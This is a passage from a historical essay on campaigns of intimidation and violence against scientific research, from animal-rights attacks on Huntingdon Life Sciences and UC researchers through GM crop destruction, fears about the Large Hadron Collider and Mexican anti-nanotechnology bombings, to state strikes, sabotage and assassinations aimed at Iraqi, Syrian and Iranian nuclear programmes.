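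Many of the companies gave in. The Royal Bank of Scotland refused to renew a loan of more than £20 million in January 2001. Stephens, an American investment bank, took over the debt, then withdrew the following year after becoming a target. Huntingdon lost stockbrokers, its insurance broker and its auditor. Its shares became almost worthless, although the cruelty scandal had caused part of the fall before SHAC existed. The company moved its financial base to the United States, where in September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed its listing just before trading was due to start.

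Huntingdon nevertheless survived, largely because the British government helped it. The Bank of England opened an account for it when no commercial bank would, and the government arranged insurance. Most of the drug companies that paid for its tests stayed, because the law required such tests and few laboratories could do them on the same scale. By 2007 its revenue was more than $200 million a year, well above its level when the campaign started.

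Smaller businesses received no such rescue. Breeders of laboratory cats and monkeys closed in 1999 and 2000. In 2005 the Hall family stopped breeding guinea pigs at their Staffordshire farm after six years of intimidation, during which activists stole a relative's remains from a churchyard. Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, citing costs that security had helped to raise. At Oxford, the builder of a new animal laboratory withdrew in July 2004. Work resumed about sixteen months later, and the laboratory opened in 2008.

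### Firebombs in California

The most serious attacks of the period in the United States targeted the University of California. Protesters repeatedly came to the home of Dario Ringach, a neurobiologist at its Los Angeles campus who studied vision in monkeys. In June 2006, someone left a firebomb meant for his colleague Lynn Fairbanks on her elderly neighbour's doorstep by mistake. It failed to ignite. That August, Ringach wrote "You win" to the activists, told them that he had stopped his animal research, and asked them to leave his family alone.

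In 2007 a bomb failed to go off under the car of Arthur Rosenbaum, an eye surgeon. Activists flooded the house of Edythe London, who used monkeys to study addiction, and a few months later somebody set fire to her front door. On 2 August 2008 a firebomb forced David Feldheim, a biologist at Santa Cruz, and his family to escape their house through an upstairs window, and another firebomb burned a colleague's car. In March 2009 attackers burned the car of David Jentsch, a neuroscientist in Los Angeles.

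London had written a newspaper article after the first attack explaining why she worked with animals, and she carried on with her work. In April 2009, several hundred people attended a public rally that Jentsch had organised in defence of animal research. He took the idea from Pro-Test, a group that a sixteen-year-old had started in Oxford three years earlier. Ringach returned to public life and defended animal research alongside Jentsch. Ringach's withdrawal had shown that threats could work, but the attacks on his colleagues continued, which showed other researchers that keeping quiet would not protect them.

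### Prosecutions and new laws

In March 2006, in the first major convictions of SHAC's American organisers, a jury in New Jersey found six people and SHAC's American branch guilty under the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 and other statutes. The organisers received sentences of one to six years. Prosecutors did not need to prove that the defendants had carried out the vandalism themselves. They relied heavily on the group's website, which had published targets' personal details and celebrated attacks. The defendants argued that the website's content was protected speech, but an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2009, with one of three judges dissenting.

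Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in November 2006. The older law protected laboratories, farms and other animal enterprises. The new one also covered the property of people and companies connected with them, such as a bank or an insurer. It made it a crime to use threats, vandalism or harassment to put those people or their families in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Penalties rise with the damage, up to life imprisonment if somebody dies. The act exempts peaceful protest and other speech that the constitution protects.

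Civil-liberties lawyers feared that the act would frighten lawful protesters by labelling them terrorists, and its early use partly supported that fear. In 2009 prosecutors charged four people over demonstrations at the homes of University of California researchers. A judge dismissed the case in 2010 because prosecutors had not stated clearly in the indictment what the four were alleged to have done. Most later convictions under the act involved releasing mink from fur farms. Nobody has been convicted of the Santa Cruz firebombings.

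Britain went further, with a 2005 law that made it an offence to interfere with an animal research organisation's contracts through criminal acts or threats. Police arrested about 30 activists in May 2007, and in January 2009 a court sentenced seven people connected with SHAC to between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. Attacks in Britain fell sharply in these years. The arrests were probably the main reason, since so few people had been running the campaign, though public support for researchers was also growing.

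### Who left, and who gave in

Few scientists are known by name to have given up their research because of intimidation. Besides Ringach, the clearest case is Michael Podell, who used cats to study AIDS at Ohio State University. After threats, he resigned a tenured post in 2002 and went into private veterinary practice, leaving behind a large federal grant. Colin Blakemore, an Oxford physiologist, kept working through more than a decade of letter bombs and attacks on his home.

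Surveys suggest that the effect went beyond resignations. The journal *Nature* polled nearly 1,000 biomedical scientists for a 2011 article. Almost a quarter said that activism had harmed them or somebody they knew, and a smaller number had changed the direction or practice of their research. More than 90 per cent still considered animal research essential. The poll missed people who had already left science or never entered it, so it probably understates the losses. However, scientists with the strongest feelings may have been more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the losses.

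Animal research kept growing overall. British laboratories carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2000 and 3.6 million in 2009, mainly because they were breeding more genetically modified mice. Work on monkeys, cats and dogs was far more vulnerable to intimidation, since it involved few researchers and suppliers and drew the strongest public feeling.

Much of the difference between SHAC's results and Kaczynski's comes from what each victim could do to stop the danger. A bank that dropped Huntingdon lost one small customer and was left alone, usually within weeks. Ringach could end the visits to his home by ending his experiments. A computer scientist in 1993 had no similar way to end the threat, and neither did the physicists at Sterling Hall, who did not know they were in danger. The Luddites' hosiers and the Kent farmers had also given in to people who lived nearby, could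 come back, and wanted something specific.

Companies and people who only supported the work also had less to lose by giving in than those who did it. Huntingdon would have gone out of business if it had stopped testing on animals, so its directors held out even after the assault on Cass. Its bankers did not depend on the testing. But they were also easier to replace. Another lender or a government could take over from a bank within months, whereas Podell's university could not easily find someone else with his training who was willing to take over his experiments on cats.

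## Public fear of new science, with and without violence, 1975–2017

Animal-rights militants attacked scientists for harming animals. Since the 1970s, critics of other sciences have made a larger accusation, that an experiment could endanger everyone on Earth, but it has often led to no violence. The most heated dispute over genetic engineering produced no violent campaign, and nobody attacked the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people thought would destroy the planet. In Mexico, however, bombers who opposed nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, badly injured a researcher, although most people knew little about the field.

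### The recombinant-DNA dispute

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus to genes from bacteria. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, telephoned Berg to object that if the virus could also cause cancer in people, the bacteria might spread it.

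Berg did not go ahead with his experiment, and by 1974 many molecular biologists had agreed to postpone the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 150 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conditions into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4, the strictest.

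The scientists had publicised the danger themselves, which led to about five years of hearings, draft laws and attempts to get injunctions. Fredrickson (1991) argues in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. He directed the NIH during the dispute, so he had reason to prefer that scientists regulate themselves.

The best-known hearings took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a newspaper and summoned the university's scientists to City Hall on 23 June 1976. He compared the research to Frankenstein. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, testified that altered organisms might escape and infect people. Science for the People, whose members had picketed the Army's mathematicians in Wisconsin, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards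 a daycare centre (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it by three months, and asked a board of residents to study the risk. The board included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to the critics. In January 1977, after months of questioning scientists, it recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council adopted the board's proposals the next month. Vellucci had fought for a complete ban, but The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that he voted for the final ordinance.

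David Clem, who sat on the council, told GBH News that the board had "neutralized" the issue by slowing it down and taking it away from grandstanding politicians (*Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026). Clem later made money developing property for biotechnology companies, but King, who did not get the rules he wanted, also calls the rules that were adopted a step forward.

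The hearings delayed Cambridge's researchers by about six months, but the resulting rules later attracted companies. Phillip Sharp, the biologist whom Kaczynski would threaten in 1995, attended the hearings in 1976 and later co-founded the drug company Biogen. He says Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the city had already settled what companies could do. The rules remained in place after an accident in 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink and the company's president took samples from the sewers. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed similar rules.

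Nobody is known to have been planning violence over recombinant DNA, so there is little basis for crediting the hearings with preventing it. American radicals set off many bombs in the 1970s over other causes, but none of their groups took up this issue.

### Crops in open fields

Violence against genetic engineering began once experiments moved outdoors. In 1987 activists in California pulled up strawberry plants the night before scientists were due to spray them with modified bacteria. The scientists replanted what they could and went ahead. In 1998 a farmers' movement in the Indian state of Karnataka announced a campaign called "Cremate Monsanto", after the American seed company, and burned trial plots of genetically modified cotton in front of the press. *Farmer-suicide in India* reports that farmers in two districts consented to the burning, and that after a second round in 2002 the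 movement compensated some farmers while others asked for police protection. India still approved the cotton in 2002, and within about a decade it covered most of the country's cotton fields.

European activists had more effect, particularly on research. A field trial needs open ground and at least one growing season, so a few people can destroy a year's data in an hour, or several years' data if the crop is vines. At Colmar in eastern France, a public research institute was testing grapevines modified to resist a virus. It had invited winegrowers and opponents of genetic engineering onto a committee that guided the trial. An intruder destroyed the vines in 2009, the institute replanted them, and in August 2010, 65 activists uprooted them for good. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* concludes that a small part of the public will always refuse such a dialogue, but it also raises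 the possibility that the destruction expressed a wish to be heard in some other way.

French law still permits field trials, but the last one took place in 2013 and nobody has applied to hold another since, according to the French agriculture ministry's account in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*. Researchers moved trials to Britain and Argentina. The destruction probably did much to end the French trials, since few scientists will spend years preparing an experiment that somebody is likely to uproot. French farmers also increased their commercial growing of genetically modified maize from 493 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, before the government stopped them. It is harder to say how much the destruction contributed to that decision, since most French people disliked the crops and politicians could gain votes by banning them. In the Netherlands, fear of protests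 was enough to block field trials, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*.

Security could save a trial, but it was expensive. In 2012 a British group announced it would "decontaminate" a plot of modified wheat at Rothamsted, a research station north of London. The wheat gave off a scent that repelled aphids in the laboratory. In *How to eat an idea*, a scientist who worked on the trial and had seen vandals wreck earlier plots there recalls how disturbing the threat was. Police and fences kept the protesters out, and the trial finished, though the wheat did not repel aphids in the field. Security cost about £2.2 million, roughly three times as much as the research.

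### Arson at Michigan State and Washington

On 31 December 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front set fire to Agriculture Hall at Michigan State University to attack a project that helped developing countries use genetically modified crops. The fire hurt nobody, but it caused about $1.1 million in damage and destroyed the project's office and many of its records. Frank Ambrose received nine years in prison in 2008, and Marius Mason, then known as Marie, received nearly 22 years in 2009 for this and another arson. The judge called the case "an abandonment of the marketplace of ideas", as Fox News reported in *Activist gets nearly 22 years in prison for Michigan State University arson*.

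In May 2001, another cell of the same movement burned the University of Washington's horticulture centre in Seattle, targeting Toby Bradshaw, a geneticist who studied poplars. The arsonists believed he was genetically engineering trees, though he bred them mainly by ordinary crossing. The fire also destroyed his colleagues' work on endangered plants. Rebuilding cost about $7 million, and Bradshaw continued his research.

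Michigan State's president, Lou Anna Simon, warned of an "enormous 'people' cost" if such attacks scared researchers away (Claims Journal, 2008). The people in those buildings suffered severe losses, but there is no sign that either fire slowed genetic engineering, which hundreds of other American laboratories and several large companies were also working on. By 2017 farmers worldwide were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares.

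### Physicists accused of risking the planet

Fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth are older than the Large Hadron Collider. In 1974 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick speculated that smashing heavy atomic nuclei together might create an unusually dense form of matter. Someone at a conference asked what would happen if it grew by absorbing everything around it. The Bevalac, an accelerator in Berkeley, was about to begin such collisions with heavier nuclei. In January 1978 a committee there discussed the question for a day and a half and unanimously decided that there was no danger.

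Few people outside physics heard of the committee until 1993, when Subal Das Gupta and Gary Westfall mentioned in a magazine article that scientists had met "behind closed doors" to decide whether to abandon the experiments. The FBI then put both men on a list of possible Unabomber targets. Agents searched Westfall's mail until a month after Kaczynski's arrest and found nothing. Kapusta, who had suggested the article and drafted the passage that alarmed the FBI, later requested the FBI's records and learned that neither man's name appeared in Kaczynski's papers (*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, 2008).

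The next scare came in 1999, over a new collider at Brookhaven on Long Island. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, answered a worried letter in *Scientific American*. He dismissed the idea that the machine would make dangerous black holes. He mentioned another hypothetical danger, particles called strangelets that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, but called a disaster "not plausible". A London newspaper soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Devine (2007), Wilczek's wife, writes that the magazine had cut his careful reply down to its most dramatic part. She also quotes Jos Engelen, a senior scientist at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as saying that CERN officials were now told to say the probability of disaster was zero, not very small.

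CERN was then building the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, to collide protons at several times the energy of any earlier machine. Critics feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

### CERN's safety argument

CERN replied mainly by pointing to cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that each of the collider's two largest detectors would record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of the collider's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times.

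This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two protons colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that most black holes made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge, which would slow them until they stopped inside the Earth. Even uncharged ones would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. If these black holes were dangerous, such stars would have disappeared long ago.

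The argument that black holes from colliders posed no danger changed twice between 1999 and 2008. In 1999 physicists said that colliders lacked the energy to make black holes. New theories with extra dimensions of space then suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might make them, so CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Nobody has observed this evaporation, and a few physicists doubted the reasoning behind it. CERN's 2008 argument from dense stars works even if Hawking was wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats these changes as a reason for courts to examine such risks themselves.

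The changes gave outsiders a fair reason to be suspicious, but the final argument was the strongest because it relied on the fewest assumptions. A better complaint is that four of the five scientists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. Richard Posner, an American judge, had already criticised Brookhaven for choosing reviewers who wanted its experiments to go ahead, and the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed that a separate team try to prove a collider dangerous. CERN could have appointed such a team at little cost.

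### What the threats were

On 5 September 2008, five days before the collider started up, Highfield (2008) reported in the *Daily Telegraph* that Wilczek had received death threats. The source was Brian Cox, a British physicist working on the project. The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment* quoted no other witness, but it made the problem sound broader by citing Cox as saying that members of the team had received threats.

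The best confirmation of the threats comes from MIT, where Wilczek worked. Its spokeswoman, Jen Hirsch, told Computerworld for *MIT physicist gets death threat over collider experiment* that the campus and city police knew about them. She also said that Wilczek had spent six years on a scientific committee for the collider but was no longer involved with it. Neither MIT nor the police published the wording of the threats or named a sender, and there is no known arrest, so it is impossible to tell whether one person or several wrote them, or whether any writer meant to carry them out. Wilczek had supported the US government in a lawsuit over the collider, and the scare of 1999 had made him well known to people who feared such machines, which may be why he received the threats.

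Much of the other hostility fell short of a threat. CERN received many worried phone calls and emails, and one letter called its scientists "evil and dangerous", according to Moseman's *Letter to LHC Scientists*. On the day the collider started up, hackers calling themselves the Greek Security Team defaced a web page belonging to one of its detectors. Their message boasted about the break-in and did not mention black holes, according to *Hackers attack Large Hadron Collider* (Physics Today, 2008). In 2012 a French court convicted Adlène Hicheur, a physicist on one of the collider's experiments, of plotting terrorism with a member of al-Qaeda's North African branch. The plot had nothing to do with fear of the collider, and the targets the two men had discussed were elsewhere in France.

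### The lawsuits

Opponents of the collider also went to court. Swiss judges dismissed a case in 2008 because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email, without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American* in 1999, sued the American agencies that had helped pay for the machine. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, but wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". Johnson (2009) found in *The Black Hole Case* that no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

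The appeals failed too. In March 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). That August, a US appeals court ruled in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle Wagner to sue. It added that winning would have changed nothing, since the United States did not control CERN.

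Physicists were often rude to their critics. John Ellis, who led the 2008 review, called them "nuts", and Cox used a cruder word. But CERN's scientists also answered thousands of emails from the public and published their reasoning in full.

A fault delayed the collider far more than its opponents did. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the start-up, a bad electrical connection caused a helium leak that tore equipment from the tunnel floor, and the first collisions did not happen until November 2009. Ellis had told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Johnson objects that this would prove nothing, because a tiny black hole might grow unnoticed for years. His logic is right, but public fear faded once the collider was running and nothing had happened.

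### The Mexican parcel bombs

In April 2011 a parcel bomb meant for the head of engineering and nanotechnology at a university in Tultitlán, near Mexico City, wounded a security guard. A new group called Individualists Tending to the Wild, known by its Spanish initials ITS, said it had sent the bomb. Its early statements borrowed heavily from Kaczynski. The group objected to nanotechnology as a source of pollution and as the most advanced technology of a civilisation it wanted to end.

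The worst bombing was on 8 August, at the Monterrey Institute of Technology's campus in Mexico City. Armando Herrera Corral, who directed its technology-transfer centre, received a parcel he found odd and asked a colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves López, to open it. The explosion pierced Aceves's lung and burned Herrera's legs. *Armed Resistance* (Phillips, 2012) lists further bombs that year at three universities and at the Mexican office of Greenpeace, which ITS considered too moderate. Staff found most of these in time, but one burned a teacher's hand in Pachuca.

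Herrera gave up his post as director and took another at the same institute. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, some perhaps from imitators, and several universities began searching bags and escorting visitors. But enrolment in Mexican nanotechnology courses rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who ran a nanotechnology department in Puebla, said that researchers would not change fields, because doing so would mean losing decades of work. Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group, a peaceful organisation that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, thought the bombs were helping the industry by giving people a choice of "nanotech or the bomb".

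### Attacks that ITS claimed

ITS probably sent the bomb to the Monterrey Institute, because police found a charred text in the wreckage that resembled the group's statement. Its claim to have killed a scientist is much less certain. On 8 November 2011, a gunman in Cuernavaca shot dead Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnologist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. ITS claimed the murder only in February 2013. Phillips had reviewed the group's attacks six months earlier and listed no killing. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) nevertheless presents the murder as an established ITS attack and calls the victim a nanotechnologist.

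No court has found that ITS killed Méndez Salinas, and the group's claim is poor evidence. In 2017 it also claimed the murder of Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman found dead on the same university's main campus, but a court later convicted her boyfriend. ITS could have learned of Méndez Salinas's killing from the newspapers. The killing should therefore count as claimed but unproven.

The same caution applies to the 48 attacks that Lubrano says the wider ITS network claimed in several countries, because a count of claims does not show how many attacks took place. Some were certainly real. In January 2017 a parcel bomb injured Óscar Landerretche, the chairman of Chile's state copper company, at his home in Santiago, and a court later convicted a man of sending it.

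### Zurich and Genoa

In April 2010 Swiss police stopped a car near Zurich and found explosives and a letter claiming responsibility for an attack on a nanotechnology centre that IBM was building nearby. In 2011 a court sentenced the car's three occupants to between three and four years in prison. IBM opened the centre that year, and the plot caused no known delay.

On 7 May 2012, two men on a motorcycle shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg outside his home in Genoa. A cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation, a loose Italian network that had been sending parcel bombs since 2003, claimed the attack. Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai admitted it at their trial, and in 2013 the court sentenced Cospito to about ten years and Gai to about nine. Physics Today's *Scientists under attack by eco-anarchist groups* (2012) reported that the federation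 wanted to join groups abroad in targeting people who worked on nuclear power and nanotechnology. Adinolfi survived, and his company continued its work.

### Why some fears turned violent

The size of the feared harm does not explain which sciences people attacked. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider feared the end of the world, yet they sued and wrote letters, while activists who mainly feared contaminated fields and corporate control of seeds repeatedly destroyed crops. How firmly people believe in a danger may matter more than what the danger is. Many people who telephoned CERN in 2008 wanted reassurance, and they might have acted differently had they been sure they were about to die.

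Open channels for objection are a weak explanation too. They seem to have worked in Cambridge, but activists destroyed the Colmar vines even though opponents helped to guide the trial. Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power by an overwhelming majority in June 2011, yet the anarchists shot Adinolfi eleven months later. No court heard the case of the collider's critics on its merits, and they did not turn to violence. Public hearings can reduce the number of angry opponents by satisfying people who want safer research, but they will not satisfy a group that wants to end industrial society.

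Attackers need targets they can reach, which helps to explain why so many of them chose crops. But inaccessibility cannot explain the lack of violence in Cambridge, where the disputed laboratory stood in a crowded city, or at CERN. The collider was about 100 metres underground, but thousands of physicists connected with it worked in ordinary offices and universities around the world.

The best predictor of violence is whether the issue was taken up by an organised group that already accepted bombing, arson or destroying crops. The Earth Liberation Front had been burning buildings for years before it attacked Michigan State, and the Informal Anarchist Federation had sent many bombs before its members shot Adinolfi. No such group took up recombinant DNA or the collider. ITS fits this pattern less well, because it announced itself with its first university bomb, so nobody could have used its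 existence as a warning. However, Mexican intelligence officials told Phillips that its members came from circles that had been blowing up bank machines for about a decade.

A project can be attacked even in the absence of such a group, since Kaczynski acted alone. Nine years without an attack on the collider also do not prove that the danger was small. If the chance of an attack had been one in ten every year from 2008 to 2017, there would still have been a 39 per cent chance of no attack at all. The fear also peaked for only a few weeks around the start-up, which left a lone attacker little time to prepare. Kaczynski's first bomb came about seven years after he wrote that he wanted to kill.

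## State attacks on nuclear programmes, 1980–2026

Between 1980 and 2026, governments that feared a rival's nuclear programme bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria, sabotaged machinery and killed scientists. Several of these attacks destroyed their targets completely, but Syria's is the only programme that a single raid seems to have ended.

### The raids on Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different design that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a step towards an Arab atomic bomb.

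Israel tried to stop Iraq's reactor project before the reactor was built. According to Fuhrmann, it asked Iran about a joint attack in 1977, but Iran was not interested. Reiter recounts that Israeli agents blew up reactor parts at a factory in southern France in April 1979, and may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. In 1980 Mossad allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, to warn other Europeans against helping Iraq (Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*).

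Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and eight days later Iranian jets hit the Osirak site. They damaged laboratories and pipes but did little damage to the reactor. The pilots were on their way back from another raid and may not have known what they were bombing, so it is unclear whether Iran was trying to stop Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. Afterwards Iraq kept international inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe.

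On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would have used the reactor to build bombs to use against Israel, and that a later raid on a working reactor would have spread radiation over Baghdad. His policy of stopping hostile neighbours from getting nuclear weapons became known in Israel as the Begin doctrine.

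### Did the raid stop an Iraqi bomb?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argued more carefully that the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb by the 1991 Gulf War, and that sanctions and inspections after Iraq's defeat meant it never got another chance. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, likewise argues that later events turned a technical delay into a much longer one, though it wrongly states that the raid caused no casualties.

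Pollack is right only if Osirak could have made enough plutonium for a bomb within about ten years. A bomb takes at least five kilograms. The CIA thought the reactor could make about one kilogram a year, the Iraqis two, the French four and the Israelis eight. Making enough for a first bomb would therefore have taken between seven months and five years. The CIA also thought that Iraq could make ten kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor's core with uranium, but would struggle to hide this.

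Reiter, who collected these estimates, argues that Iraq could not have hidden any serious plutonium production. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving heavy, radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could withhold. The argument is weaker for the years after 1989, because Iraq had agreed to the French presence only until then. But France would still have controlled the fuel, and in 1991 Iraqi scientists had yet to solve many of the problems of building the bomb itself.

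The Iraqi evidence mostly supports Reiter. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, called the idea of secretly making plutonium at Osirak "delusional" and said weapons work began only after the raid. Mahdi Obeidi, another scientist, doubted the reactor could produce bomb material quickly. The claim that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979 comes from a third scientist, Khidhir Hamza, who contradicted himself about whether Iraq could have fooled the inspectors. Former colleagues and a weapons inspector accused him of exaggerating his role.

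In 1979 Saddam imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, which suggests that he was not rushing to build a bomb at the time. Three months after Israel's raid on Osirak, he brought Jafar back to the programme and said that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme eventually grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and Iraq hid the weapons work from inspectors. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 summary of Braut-Hegghammer's research, concludes that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how, which it could have used later in an uninspected reactor. Saddam probably did want a bomb eventually, as Israel believed, but Osirak was not about to provide one.

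The growth in staff and money overstates the effect of the raid, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the decade and might have expanded the programme anyway. Braut-Hegghammer's word for Iraq's position in 1991, "threshold", also seems too strong. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994. Even without the raid, Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by the Gulf War. But if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the secret programme might well have produced a bomb sooner than Osirak would have.

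The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, which bombing alone had not done. Many American bombs missed, and the enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah stayed largely intact until American missiles hit it in January 1993.

### Syria's reactor

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be easy but refused, because he believed that attacking a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed and wrecked the reactor that September. Syria then bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning what had stood there.

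Syria is not known to have tried again. This makes al-Kibar the best case for preventive strikes, but nobody can reliably estimate how long the raid delayed the programme. Civil war broke out in 2011, and jihadists later overran much of the region around the site, so Syria would have had trouble running a reactor there anyway. The raid denied Syria perhaps three or four years of operation before the war. Investigators also never found a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, which Syria would have needed to use the reactor's plutonium in a bomb.

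### Stuxnet

Iran enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges at Natanz, south of Tehran. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, partly separate from the heavier ones. In 2009 and 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet damaged some of these machines by changing their speed while the control room's instruments showed nothing unusual. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. The two countries apparently wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a war.

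Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. A delay of a few months is more plausible than the eighteen months to two years that some American officials estimated, because Iran replaced the machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Production would presumably have grown faster without the sabotage. The operation may also have given Israel a reason to put off an air raid.

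### The killing of Iranian scientists

In January 2010 a bomb killed a Tehran physicist while the Stuxnet sabotage was still under way. That November, attackers killed one Iranian nuclear scientist and wounded another, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. MacIver (2010), in *Killing The Dr. Evils of Iran*, saw the November attacks as a shift from sabotaging machines to killing the people behind them, though the January bombing shows that the two methods overlapped.

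In an article published by Georgia Tech, two political scientists count ten scientists in the Iranian programme killed between 2007 and early June 2025. The most senior was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the programme's architect. He was killed in November 2020 by a remotely operated machine gun, in an attack that *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig, 2024) attributes to Israel. In its June 2025 bombing campaign, Israel killed at least 14 more scientists, including Abbasi-Davani, and this time openly acknowledged killing them.

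The argument for killing scientists is that a few people hold knowledge a programme cannot easily replace, and that their deaths may frighten others away. It is weak for enrichment, since thousands of Iranians work in the nuclear programme and the methods are in manuals and lecture notes. It is stronger for bomb design. According to international inspectors, Iran stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, so by 2025 the people with direct experience were few and ageing.

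Iran seems to have had replacements even for Fakhrizadeh. The political scientists describe the men killed in June 2025 as his potential successors, so his death had not removed Iran's expertise. The killing also made Iran's politics more hostile to restraint. Within days, parliament passed a law that required more enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. In April 2021, just after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what its power station needed. It had already been expanding the programme since President Donald Trump abandoned a nuclear agreement in 2018, so the attacks were not the only cause.

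Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much delay these killings caused, because outsiders can't see which experiments stalled or how many students chose another subject. Intimidation probably worked less well on Iranian physicists than on the German rocket engineers whom Mossad threatened in Egypt in the 1960s. The Germans had well-paid jobs waiting at home, while the Iranians had fewer ways out and their government could honour the dead as martyrs.

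### The twelve-day campaign of June 2025

By the summer of 2025 Iran could have made the uranium for a bomb quickly, but American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military leaders, with the stated aim of preventing Iran from building a bomb. The United States joined nine days later, striking enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. Within twelve days the two countries had destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant whose location was known.

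The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* predicted that Israel's opening attack would set Iran's nuclear programme back only slightly and probably temporarily, partly because Israel could not destroy the deep underground site at Fordow without American help. The United States then bombed Fordow, but early intelligence estimates of the delay ranged from several months to a few years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025)).

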